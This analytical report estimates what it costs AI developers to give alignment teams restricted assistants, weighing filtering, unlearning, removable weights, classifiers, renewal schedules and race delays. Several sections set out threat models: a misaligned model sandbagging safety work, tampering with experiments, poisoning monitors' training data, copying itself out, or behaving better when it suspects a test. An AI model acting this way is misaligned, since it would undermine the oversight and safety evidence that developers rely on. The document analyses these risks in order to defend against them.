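| Filtered, with 10 hours of engineering that needs the removed subject, updated | 14% | 19% | 23% |
| Full model with 35% of engineering sent to a frozen fallback | 8% | 13% | 17% |

For the lightly filtered model, nearly all the loss after two years comes from freezing it. If the developer keeps updating the model and it stays 10% slower than the full model at engineering, the loss falls because engineering takes up a shrinking share of the project. A developer that budgets for only one filtered model is therefore choosing a much harsher restriction than the filter itself, though updating has its own downsides.

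When the restriction removes autonomy, by contrast, the gap widens even though the developer updates the model as often as it can. The updated question-answering model gets better at ideas, reading and writing, but a person still has to run the code, and people don't get faster with each generation. The example therefore keeps its engineering speedup at 2.

The filtered model in the fifth row has the same problem on a smaller scale. The team still has to do 10 hours of engineering without help while the rest of its work speeds up. This matches the trend in the filtering experiments, where filtering hurt larger models more on the removed subject, and it suggests that a team should reconsider each year which subjects it needs. Supplying documents would help here too.

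If a classifier sends some requests to a fallback model, the assistant improves with every release on all other requests. Answers to the rerouted requests improve only when the developer updates the fallback, as Anthropic did when it replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 for biology and chemistry.

### Better tools for a frozen model

A fixed assistant can become more useful in absolute terms if people build better software around it. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* is by a researcher who studies how to break a neural network's parameters into parts that people can understand. The researcher thought that if frontier progress stopped, 6 to 12 months of work on tools could make this research 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier.

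The team had spent most of its time training toy models with many combinations of settings, studying the plots, adjusting the training method and starting again. The author proposed having a large group of agents each carry out a few rounds of this, while people read a selection of the results and chose what to explore next. Even a list of mediocre suggestions from the agents might help a good researcher notice the real problem.

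The estimated gain is relative to the team's pace a year earlier, so some of it had already happened. The author thinks the team had recently become 1.5 to 2 times as fast, which leaves a further gain of roughly 1.5 to 3.3 times from new tools.

Two months later, the author lowered the estimate for the team's current work to 1.5 to 2 times the old pace. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so training runs took more than three hours instead of less than one, and the results were harder to interpret. These are one researcher's guesses about one project, and the correction is at least as informative as the original estimate. Tools help most when experiments are short and have clear scores. Even instant engineering would give the invented team a multiplier of only 2.64 with today's full model, so it could not reach a threefold gain this way.

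Tools can still close much of the gap. If they raised the frozen, lightly filtered model's engineering speedup from 4.5 to 9, its output loss after one year would be 11% instead of 21%, assuming the full model's speedup of 10 already includes the same tools.

A question-answering model would gain much less, since the author's plan depends on agents. A developer could write software that runs the model's code and returns the errors automatically, but that would make the model an agent again.

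### Whether the work gets harder as well

A team whose assistant doesn't improve can also fall behind as the amount of research needed grows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that keeping a developer's models safe currently takes as much research each year as the team could do in 1.59 years without AI, which is exactly what it produces with the question-answering model. If the amount needed grows by 25% a year, the team will be doing 80% of the necessary research after one year and 64% after two. With the full model, it would do more than enough in both years.

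Nobody has measured how fast the requirement grows, but the number of models to study is rising. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in less than six months, and in the second half of 2026 it had three internal models that it has not released.

It is less clear whether each new model is harder to align. 机器之心 reports automated alignment audits of four models that Anthropic post-trained at about the same time, where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Stronger models scored better, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan takes this as a sign that stronger pre-trained models generalise better from alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test and may have behaved better as a result.

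Other evidence suggests that stronger models are harder to monitor, even if they behave better. OpenAI found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan answers that monitoring models can improve at the same pace. This is reasonable for a developer that keeps updating its monitors, but a frozen assistant would have to monitor increasingly capable models with the same ability it has now.

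Some alignment work grows mostly in volume. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, tasks that automatically reward a model, and a mistake in one reward can train the model to chase scores or misbehave. An assistant that can find such mistakes today should still find them in similar environments next year, and the developer can run more copies as the number of environments grows.

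## Budgeting for a separate restricted model line

In the two-year projection, the hypothetical team lost 34% of its output with a frozen, lightly filtered model, but only 1% when the developer made a new version every year. Making yearly versions requires the developer to run a second model line (a series of models built and updated together) with its own training data, training runs and tests. The expense is part of the restriction's safety tax, which is the extra money, extra time or lost performance that comes with a safer way of building or using AI.

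### What a second line needs

A second line should cost less than the first. Much of the cost of a frontier model is research into how to train it, and both lines can use the results.

| Cost | Paid once | Returns with each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Deciding what to remove, labelling examples, training the filter | Running the filter on new data |
| Pretraining | Nothing | A full run, unless the developer reuses an old pretrained model |
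| Post-training | Adapting the main line's training tasks | A full round, with a check that no task teaches the removed subject |
| Testing the restriction | Writing the tests | Running them, and trying to retrain the removed subject into the model |
| Serving | Setting up a second service | Chips for as long as anyone uses the model |
| Staff | Hiring | Salaries |

Filtering data is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues filtered theirs in about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that is less than $9,000, and filtering a dataset 50 times as large would cost less than half a million dollars.

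Testing is easier to underfund. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to restore each removed subject with about half a million tokens of text, and they expect that a much larger attempt would partly succeed even against a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 300 million tokens, 600 times as much. A developer that ran only the smaller test could easily overestimate how well its restriction works. The developer should also repeat the test whenever the alignment team retrains the assistant on the team's own material, since AISI found that filtering protein models worked but that the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

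Serving a separate model can be expensive for a small team, because a large model occupies a group of chips whether or not anyone is using it. Suppose the smallest group of chips that can run the model could serve 400 agents at once, and the alignment team runs 100. Each answer then uses four times as much chip time as it would if the chips were serving 400 agents.

### Pretraining again on filtered data

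The most direct method is to train a second model from scratch on filtered data, which takes about as much computation as pretraining the full model. Each combination of removable subjects needs its own run, so covering every combination of four subjects would take 16 runs. Roland and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, but an alignment team may need only one restricted version.

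A developer could also pretrain the restricted model first, then make the full model by teaching a copy the missing subjects. Roland and colleagues tried this with 800-million-parameter models. The missing subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which together made up about 1% of the text. Training took no more computation in total than training one ordinary model, and the results were close to those of separate training runs on filtered text.

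If this worked at the frontier, the developer wouldn't need a second pretraining run. But the full model, which is also the commercial product, might be worse at the subjects it learned last. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that adding material after pretraining may be less effective than including it from the start.

### Unlearning, then distilling into a fresh model

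Unlearning a subject is much cheaper than pretraining, but it mostly suppresses a model's outputs on the subject and leaves the underlying capability in place. Lee, Foote and colleagues demonstrated this with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained one model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

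A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Copying the outputs did not pass on the knowledge hidden in the old weights. A developer can therefore make a model unlearn a subject and then distil it into a new one.

To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old model instead of starting from nothing:

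new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. A larger α removes the knowledge more thoroughly, but the model then takes more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as filtering and used 60% to 80% as much computation. It required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

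The saving is probably smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues measured computation in training steps, and each distillation step also involves running the old model. If the two models are the same size, this adds about a third to the computation per step, which cancels at least half of the saving.

The method is more attractive to a developer that already distils its large models into smaller, cheaper ones, because unlearning first adds little to the cost. But it may reduce the model's ability. When Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters, the MMLU score fell by 4.88%. They suspect they trained it too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining used.

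### Putting the knowledge in removable weights

A developer can instead train one model so that the unwanted knowledge collects in a known set of weights, then set those weights to zero. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced this approach. In one test, the researchers directed what a model learned from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into a small part of the network, then removed that part. Even after retraining on virology, the model's prediction error had risen by 0.182 on dangerous biology but only 0.032 on ordinary web text.

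Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, and used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Text labelled as biology could update only the removable weights. For some of the other text, they switched those weights off so the model learned to work without them. Like Rathi and Radford, they measured the side effects as lost computation, which was 5% on general knowledge and 38% on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry.

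In principle, a developer can get both models from a single training run, the full one before it removes the weights and the restricted one after. But in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the full model was bad at biology, with a penalty of 85%, because most of the network had never learned from biology text. When they relaxed the masking, the penalty fell to 30%, and the restricted version still lost most of its ability in biology. A developer would have to decide whether it could sell a full model with that weakness.

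GRAM, the method in Roland and colleagues' study, does better on this point. They added a module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network, each a tenth the size of the component beside it. During training, text about virology always updated the virology module, and updated the rest of the network about half the time. With a subject's module switched on, the model was about as good at that subject as a model trained on it normally. One training run replaced five runs on filtered data, and the modules worked in combination, although the model had never trained with all of them on.

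GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When only half the data had labels, filtered models predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. GRAM models did only as well as an ordinary model at 60%, because much of what they learned from unlabelled text still went into the modules. The removal was far from complete, but a developer with an imperfect filter would prefer GRAM.

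Nobody has shown that the separation survives post-training, which matters a lot for a research assistant. Roland and colleagues also warn that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may not want. The largest model they tested had 5 billion parameters.

### Sharing one model behind classifiers

The cheapest option is to leave the model unchanged and screen its traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic system for blocking questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic. A more robust classifier, which reads each answer together with the question, used about 50% more computation than the earlier system.

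A later version of the system cut the compute needed for screening by a factor of more than 40, which implies an overhead of around 1%. A simple detector first checks activity that the main model has already computed, then sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. This version flagged 0.05% of traffic.

The developer still has to pay for testing. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and a detector that reads a model's internal activity has to be retrained for each new model.

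| Method | Extra training computation | Extra serving cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain again on filtered data | One more pretraining run, plus under 1% for the filter | A second service | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Unlearn, then distil | 60–80% of the steps of another run, or little if the developer already distils | A second service | About 2 billion parameters |
| Removable weights | About 5% with selective gradient masking | Up to 10% more active parameters in part of each layer with GRAM | 5 billion parameters |
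| Shared model with classifiers | No extra pretraining | About 1% | Models in commercial use |

Sharing one set of weights has commercial advantages. All customers use the same pool of chips, so a restricted version with few users doesn't leave any idle. The developer can also change the restriction without retraining the model. Anthropic charges the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also planned to remove the biology safeguards for selected biologists while keeping the hacking safeguards. Offering that combination with filtered models would require another training run.

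In exchange, the developer gives up the protection of a model that lacks the restricted knowledge. Anyone who steals the weights or gets around the classifiers can access all of it. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. Putting the knowledge in removable weights is a compromise. The running copy lacks it, but a thief who also took the removed weights could add it back.

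### The variants developers already maintain

Developers already pay for some variants of their models. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access for security work. The first two use GPT-5.5 with different safeguards. The third uses GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has extra training, mainly to make it more willing to help with security tasks. OpenAI did not intend this first version to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It plans further dedicated models. So a developer will maintain separately trained weights for a small group of approved users, at least when the difference is mostly in post-training.

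Claude Opus 5 is closer to a restricted assistant. Anthropic avoided training it on offensive hacking, after experimenting with reducing such abilities in the earlier Opus 4.7. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 finds software flaws at close to Mythos 5's rate but is considerably worse at exploiting them. Yet Anthropic judges its abilities in AI research and development comparable to those of Mythos 5. Anthropic also expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude Opus 5*).

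Neither company disclosed in its announcement what its variant cost to make. But Anthropic sells Opus 5 to everyone, so using it for alignment research would add almost nothing to its development cost. An alignment team that wants a model with weaker hacking skills may do best to choose one of its developer's existing models.

The restriction is mild, though. Anthropic thinks that any hacking skill Opus 5 has probably comes from general improvements in ability. If so, later models will become better hackers even without the training, and the developer would have to do more each time to maintain the restriction. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 still substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its hacking tests.

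### How often to renew the assistant

A developer with a separate line has to decide how often to make a new version. Making new versions often is expensive, but the team loses more research each month as the assistant ages.

All the money figures here are illustrative. Suppose the team's research with the full model is worth $20 million a month. In the earlier projection, a lightly filtered model that was a year old cost the team about 20 percentage points more output than an updated one, or $4 million a month. If the loss grows steadily, it rises by about $0.33 million a month with each month of age. The interval with the lowest total cost is:

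best interval = √(2 × cost of a renewal ÷ monthly growth in the loss)

I also assume that pretraining costs $40 million, post-training $8 million, and filtering and testing $6 million. A renewal from scratch then costs $54 million, and the best interval is √(2 × 54 ÷ 0.33), or about 18 months. The next table compares this with unlearning and distillation, at 70% of the cost of pretraining, and with removable weights. For removable weights, I assume that the main training run produces the restricted version and only the testing is extra. The monthly cost includes the renewals and the research lost to ageing.

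| Illustrative example | Cost of a renewal | Best interval | Monthly cost | Best interval if the frontier moves twice as fast | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain again | $54 million | 18 months | $6.0 million | 13 months | $8.5 million |
| Unlearn, then distil | $42 million | 16 months | $5.3 million | 11 months | $7.5 million |
| Removable weights | $6 million | 6 months | $2.0 million | 4 months | $2.8 million |

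If the frontier advances twice as fast, the restricted assistant falls behind twice as fast, so the best interval between updates shrinks by about 30% and the monthly cost rises by about 40%. At four times the speed, the interval would halve and the cost would double.

If every update to the restricted line requires a new pretraining run, the line costs the equivalent of 30% of the team's research, although the filter reduces output by only 1% or 2%. That percentage falls if more people use the assistant. If the research were worth $80 million a month, the developer should update the line every nine months, and the line would cost the equivalent of 15% of the research.

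The exact interval between renewals affects the budget much less than the cost of each renewal. Renewing from scratch every 12 months instead of every 18 would raise the monthly cost from $6 million to only $6.5 million. A developer can therefore time its renewals to follow major releases of the full model.

If the restricted version takes three months longer to finish than the full model, it is already three months behind when the team first uses it. In this example, that delay adds $1 million a month to the cost, however often the developer renews the restricted version, or $2 million a month if the frontier moves twice as fast. Removable weights could avoid most of the delay because both versions come from the same training run.

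## Deciding whether to restrict only the safety team's copies

A developer could restrict only the copies of the model that do alignment research and let the rest of the company use the full model. A copy is one running instance, and a developer may run thousands at once with different tools and permissions.

Restricting only the safety team's copies seems to reduce a developer's total research output only slightly. Suppose safety work makes up 10% of the developer's research, and the safety team loses 24% of its output by using a question-answering model, as the invented team did. The developer then loses 2.4% of its research (10% × 24%), compared with 24% if it restricted everyone in the same way.

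### Where the loss falls

The 2.4% is an average over two groups, one of which loses nothing. The table starts with 100 units of research, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities.

| Invented example | Safety research | Capability research | Total | Safety research per 100 units of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody restricted | 10 | 90 | 100 | 11.1 |
| Only the safety team restricted | 7.6 | 90 | 97.6 | 8.4 |
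| Everyone restricted | 7.6 | 68.4 | 76 | 11.1 |
| Only capability teams restricted | 10 | 68.4 | 78.4 | 14.6 |
| Safety team restricted, then enlarged | 10 | 86.8 | 96.8 | 11.5 |

Restricting only the safety team's copies is the one arrangement here that makes safety research fall behind capability research. Suppose the capability teams finish a new model in 12 months, and the safety work for it would also have taken 12 months with the full model. With restricted copies, the safety work takes almost 16 months, so the developer has to hold the new model back or go ahead with about a quarter of that work undone.

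The average also understates how much the safety team's loss grows. In the two-year projection, the output loss from a frozen question-answering model reached 48%. The safety team would then be working at about half speed, but the company would lose only 4.8% of its research.

The last row shows a partial remedy. If the developer raises the safety team from 10% to 13.2% of its research staff, safety output returns to its old level and capability research falls by 3.5%. This assumes that output grows in proportion to staff, which is optimistic because new people take time to learn the work. But a developer that finds a 2.4% loss acceptable should probably accept a 3.2% loss too.

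### Which risks the restriction reduces

In April 2026, Anthropic described six ways in which its Mythos Preview model could cause serious harm from inside the company if it were misaligned. Only two involve the model undermining safety research, either by doing it slightly badly on many occasions or by tampering with a few important experiments. In the other four, the model plants weaknesses in the company's code, corrupts a later model's training data, copies itself to an outside server, or keeps running inside the company without supervision. Any copy with enough access could try these, so restricting only the safety team's copies does little to prevent them.

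The unrestricted copies may also be the most capable ones anywhere. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model it did not plan to release. Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of this model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. The proposal would let a model like this keep doing capability research with all its abilities.

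The best reason to restrict the safety team's copies is to stop an untrustworthy model from shaping the safety evidence about its successor. Suppose the current model writes the tests for the next one, runs them and summarises the results. If it were trying to preserve its hidden goals in the next model, it could make a bad result look good, and the developer might then release a dangerous model.

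But the restriction has to fit that risk. Removing autonomy would help with tampering, but a question-answering model still suggests hypotheses and interprets results, and Anthropic expects its monitoring to work less well on those tasks. For them, the developer would need people or a model it has better reason to trust.

Anthropic argued in April that deliberate bad work by a model was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to implement an experiment correctly, at least on projects that were somebody's main priority, because its staff still reviewed everything important. If the invented team's engineering took four times as long with the full model, the project would take 77.9 hours, compared with 62.9 hours with an honest question-answering model. The full model becomes the worse choice once engineering takes more than 2.5 times as long. Anthropic thinks researchers would probably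 notice underperformance that frequent and severe, because they pay close attention to the quality of Claude's work.

A company can't cleanly separate the safety team's copies from the rest either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the events leading up to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents included accidental corruption of the training pipeline, which can distort safety research as much as deliberate tampering with its results. If an unrestricted copy on a capability team alters the rewards used to train the next model, the safety team's restricted assistant may measure that model honestly, but too late to prevent the damage.

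### Paying heavily for safety on a few tasks

This suggests choosing tasks to protect instead of a team. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, makes the economic case. People often object that a developer paying a large safety tax will lose to one that doesn't. Gooen replies that this assumes the developer pays it on every action. If it pays only where a catastrophe could start, the total is small:

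extra cost = share of actions protected × (cost multiplier − 1)

Making 0.1% of actions 100 times as expensive adds about 10% to the cost of the whole system. The extra money could pay for more checks while the model works, or for a different model that is easier to understand or more thoroughly vetted. At 100 times the price, an agent like those in the August study of alignment failures would still cost less than three human researchers.

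Gooen suggests that a developer study which few tasks are most critical, and he expects these to include developing and deploying frontier models. He also suggests redesigning the work so that its critical part needs only a small amount of computation. Companies already handle money this way. They give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send in requests.

He admits that the argument fails if risk is spread across too many tasks, though he doubts that it will be. I think he is half right about alignment research. Concentrated spending suits the risk that a model tampers with a few decisive experiments, but not the risk that it does slightly bad work on thousands of ordinary tasks, because no small set of tasks contains that second risk. The developer would have to rely on ordinary review to catch the slightly bad work, though a model must underperform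 very often to do much harm this way, which gives people more chances to notice.

An alignment task qualifies for the expensive treatment if one bad result could change a decision about a model and nobody would discover the mistake in time. On that standard, I would include:

- writing and scoring the tests that decide whether the developer releases its next model
- interpreting those tests and drafting the safety assessment
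- building the monitors that watch other copies, and preparing the data that trains them
- producing the training data meant to align the next model

The monitors are easy to overlook. Anthropic says it usually reviews and filters monitors' training data less strictly than other training data, and that poisoned data for a monitor is much easier to create than data that makes a whole model consistently misaligned. Most of the team's daily work would not qualify, including experiments on small models, literature surveys, and tools that somebody will test anyway.

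Suppose the qualifying tasks make up 5 of the invented team's 50 hours of engineering. If the team uses the question-answering model for those tasks and the full model for everything else, the project takes 49.4 hours, compared with 47.9 using the full model throughout. That is a 3% loss of output, compared with 24% if the team used the question-answering model throughout. Three extra hours of checking would raise the 3% loss to 9%.

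The developer could then apply the same rule to its capability teams, where other copies write code and training data for the next model. If those teams divide their time the same way, and we leave out the extra checking, the whole company would lose 3% of its research, only slightly more than the 2.4% it would lose by restricting the safety team alone. Safety research would lose 3% rather than 24%, and the restriction would cover some of the copies that could damage the next model directly.

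### Giving vetted people the stronger version

Developers already do the opposite in other fields by giving approved specialists the stronger version and everyone else the restricted one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is the most detailed example. It offered security professionals a single level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic expanded it to three levels and added its Mythos models.

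| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming software flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

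Everyone else uses the generally available models with their normal safeguards. Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and confirm they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest level within two days, but it reviews each application for the highest level in depth with the US government. By default it keeps data from approved users so it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time. An administrator assigns access to particular roles or workspaces. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose access until it complies.

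A developer could do much of this internally by giving the safety team's workspaces the full model, limiting the number of users, keeping complete logs, and restricting the capability teams. During the protests over Fable 5's frontier-development safeguard, Jeremy Howard made a similar proposal that the lab with the top model should not use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else may (Fortune, 2026). In the earlier table, restricting only the capability teams gives the best ratio of safety to capability research, but the company loses 21.6% of its total research.

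Vetting people gives a developer some reason to believe that they won't misuse the model, but not that the model will do honest work for them. A safety team with full access would therefore still need strong protection on its critical tasks. Access levels also give the developer a good deal of power over the field. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that AI companies now decide who gets the most advanced security tools. In alignment research, a company would be deciding who may study its own products most closely.

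No developer appears to run a standing programme that gives outside alignment researchers a less restricted model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers access through two programmes, one for security and one for the life sciences. OpenAI covers the same two fields. Its *Trusted access for cyber* describes an invitation-only option for security researchers who need more permissive models, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted version of OpenAI's services.

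The closest programme for alignment is OpenAI's Safety Fellowship for outside researchers (OpenAI, 2026), which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) lists stipends, technical support and access to OpenAI's models among the benefits, but not reduced safeguards. An older OpenAI programme, *Early access for safety testing*, invited safety researchers to apply to use new models before release, but this did not mean lifting restrictions either. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would give priority to "safety testers", among others, as it widened access to its stronger model.

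Developers make exceptions for people who test their models. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions without harmlessness training, the stage that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, so the practical obstacles seem manageable. But the evaluators use these versions to measure a model's risks, while an alignment researcher would want to use one as an assistant for months. For now, someone outside the company who studies whether models can break out of a sandbox would probably have to qualify for an exception as a security professional, and the programme for those professionals adjusts only the cybersecurity safeguards.

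### A short decision procedure

1. Choose the tasks. List the work in which one undetected error could change whether the developer trains, releases or trusts a model. Use the full model for the rest. If the list covers most of the safety team's work, the risk is not concentrated, and the developer should compare the cost of restricting everyone with the cost of waiting.

2. Find the copies. Include every copy that can affect those tasks, whichever team uses it, and check the logs to confirm that the restriction is actually running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers missed a whole group of users for eleven months.

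3. Match the restriction to the danger. Vet users and screen requests if the worry is misuse. Require approval for actions if the worry is tampering. If the worry is dishonest judgement, give the work to people or to a more trusted model. Then measure the output loss on the chosen tasks, including the time spent checking.

4. Decide in advance what would count as failure. The developer can plant flaws of the kind a dishonest assistant might introduce and see how many reviewers catch under each arrangement. If they catch as many with the full model, the restriction is probably wasting research time. If the safety team finishes less of its planned work before each new release, the restriction is too broad or the team is too small. And if an audit finds that an unrestricted copy changed the data, code or scores behind a safety assessment, the developer restricted the wrong copies.

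## Judging whether a developer in a race would pay

Restricting only a few critical tasks keeps the output loss small, but a developer in a race may still refuse to restrict them. Competitors gain if the developer's next model comes out later, so the developer will want to know how long the lost output would delay the release.

### From output loss to delay

Suppose a developer won't release its next model until the safety team has finished work that would take 12 months with the full model. With the invented team's output loss of 24%, that work takes 15.8 months. In general:

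delay = time needed with the full model × output loss ÷ (1 − output loss)

| Restriction on the invented safety team | Output loss | Delay to 12 months of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly filtered model | 2% | 8 days |
| Question-answering model for critical tasks only | 3% | 11 days |
| Agent that needs approval for each experiment | 5% | 19 days |
| Question-answering model throughout | 24% | 3.8 months |
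| Question-answering model, frozen for two years | 48% | 11.2 months |

The delay grows faster than the output loss. From the second-to-last row to the last, the loss doubles but the delay triples.

The release is delayed by this much only if safety work is the only thing holding it up. If training the new model takes 14 months anyway, the first two months of delay in the safety work don't set the developer back in the race. Releases are also currently too frequent for each to wait for 12 months of safety work, since Anthropic released three versions of Fable in less than six months. If a release needs safety work that would take six weeks with the full model, using the question-answering model instead adds 13 days, and using the lightly filtered model adds one day.

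A developer can also add safety staff instead of allowing more time for safety research. If it enlarged the safety team enough to make up for the 24% loss, as in the earlier example, a year of capability research would take about 13 days longer, or somewhat more while the new staff learned the work. A developer that plans ahead could therefore adopt the same restriction with a delay of far less than 3.8 months.

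### How much lead there is to spend

Whether a developer can accept the delay depends on how long a lead it has over its nearest competitor. That lead is close to zero for released models, since Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. The top score on the index rises by about 14 points a year. At that rate, an 8-day delay would set a developer back about a third of a point, too little to notice, while a 3.8-month delay would set it back more than four points, over twice the gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

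Comparing only released models may miss a real lead, though. On Anthropic's own index, its unreleased November model scored almost seven points above Fable 5.2, a gap of about four months' progress at the company's recent pace. If OpenAI had nothing comparable, Anthropic could use a question-answering model throughout and still be about level with OpenAI. If OpenAI had an equally strong model, doing so would put Anthropic almost four months behind. Outsiders can't tell which is true, and the companies may not know either.

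A developer would have a better idea of how many weeks it could spare if it could compare its progress with its rivals'. In November, OpenAI published perplexity scores for its models, which measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would like competing labs to publish their progress on the same scale.

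### The safety tax and four levels of willingness

People who write about AI safety have long called this kind of burden an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". In a 2019 talk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished between reducing the tax and making developers more willing and able to pay it. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) separates lost performance, the effort of aligning a model, and the extra time before release. A restricted assistant mainly adds time before release, since customers never use the assistant itself.

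Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) gives figures for how much a developer would give up to reduce misalignment risk. Each plan assumes a different amount of political will.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets | Could it absorb 3.8 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major powers, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Easily |
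| B | The US government, which protects the lead of American companies | 1 to 3 years | Yes |
| C | The leading company, which spends much of its own lead | Part of a 2 to 9 month lead | Only with a long lead |
| D | 10 to 30 concerned people inside the company | About 3% of its computing power | No |

Under Plan C, a 3.8-month delay would use up 42% of a nine-month lead but is almost twice as long as a two-month lead. An 8-day delay would use only 13% of the two-month lead. Greenblatt measures the lead against companies less willing to spend time on misalignment, so a tie between two careful companies matters less than it seems if both would slow down and the next company is well behind.

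Under Plan D, the company would not delay anything for the safety team. If the team had to use a question-answering model, it would finish 24% less work before each release. The team would probably do better to ask for a restriction that sets its work back by days, or for closer monitoring of the full model.

### A leader that goes back to weaker models

The best-known scenario of a developer accepting such a sacrifice is the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025). They wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast rather than a recommendation, and included a second ending in which the race continues. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

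The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In late 2027 its researchers find evidence that their best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, while a Chinese project is only about two months behind. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to older models, and trains a replacement called Safer-1.

The earlier estimates left out restricted assistants like Safer-1. As *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* explains, OpenBrain assumes that Safer-1 is misaligned too, but can control it because it thinks in English that people can read. AIs do all the coding and most of the intellectual work. People read the experiment reports and the arguments for safety because they don't fully trust the AIs. The same work would take hundreds of top human researchers many years.

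OpenBrain can do this partly because the US government has the trailing American companies sell OpenBrain most of their chips, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In the model that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, where progress is proportional to compute^0.45, 2.5 times as much computing power makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. That would offset a 34% loss of research output. OpenBrain's caution therefore uses up less of its two-month lead than it otherwise would, because its American competitors' chips make up for much of the lost research.

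The forecast was fairly close on the speed of AI research. In it, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress was 50% faster than without AI in early 2026, and two to three times as fast by January 2027. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI. The forecast was less accurate about competition. It placed other companies 3 to 9 months behind one clear leader, but the released models of the top two companies are now roughly tied, and no government has moved the industry's chips to one of them.

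A developer that went back to readable models would also lose less today than in the scenario, because the best models still write out much of their reasoning in words. However, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. The loss would grow if models that reason in a form people can't read became much better at research.

### What developers have done so far

OpenAI has the longest public record of delays. In early August 2026, it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was available by September 11, so the delay lasted at most five weeks.

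OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the same month the company also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It moved research into more isolated environments, at what it called "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Where models were monitored, monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation used to run them.

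That last figure gives a rough upper limit on the loss from a continuing overhead. If all of OpenAI's research computing carried a 20% overhead and it couldn't buy more chips, progress would slow by about 8% in the same compute^0.45 model, a loss of about one month a year. The true loss is smaller because the monitoring covers only some of the company's computing.

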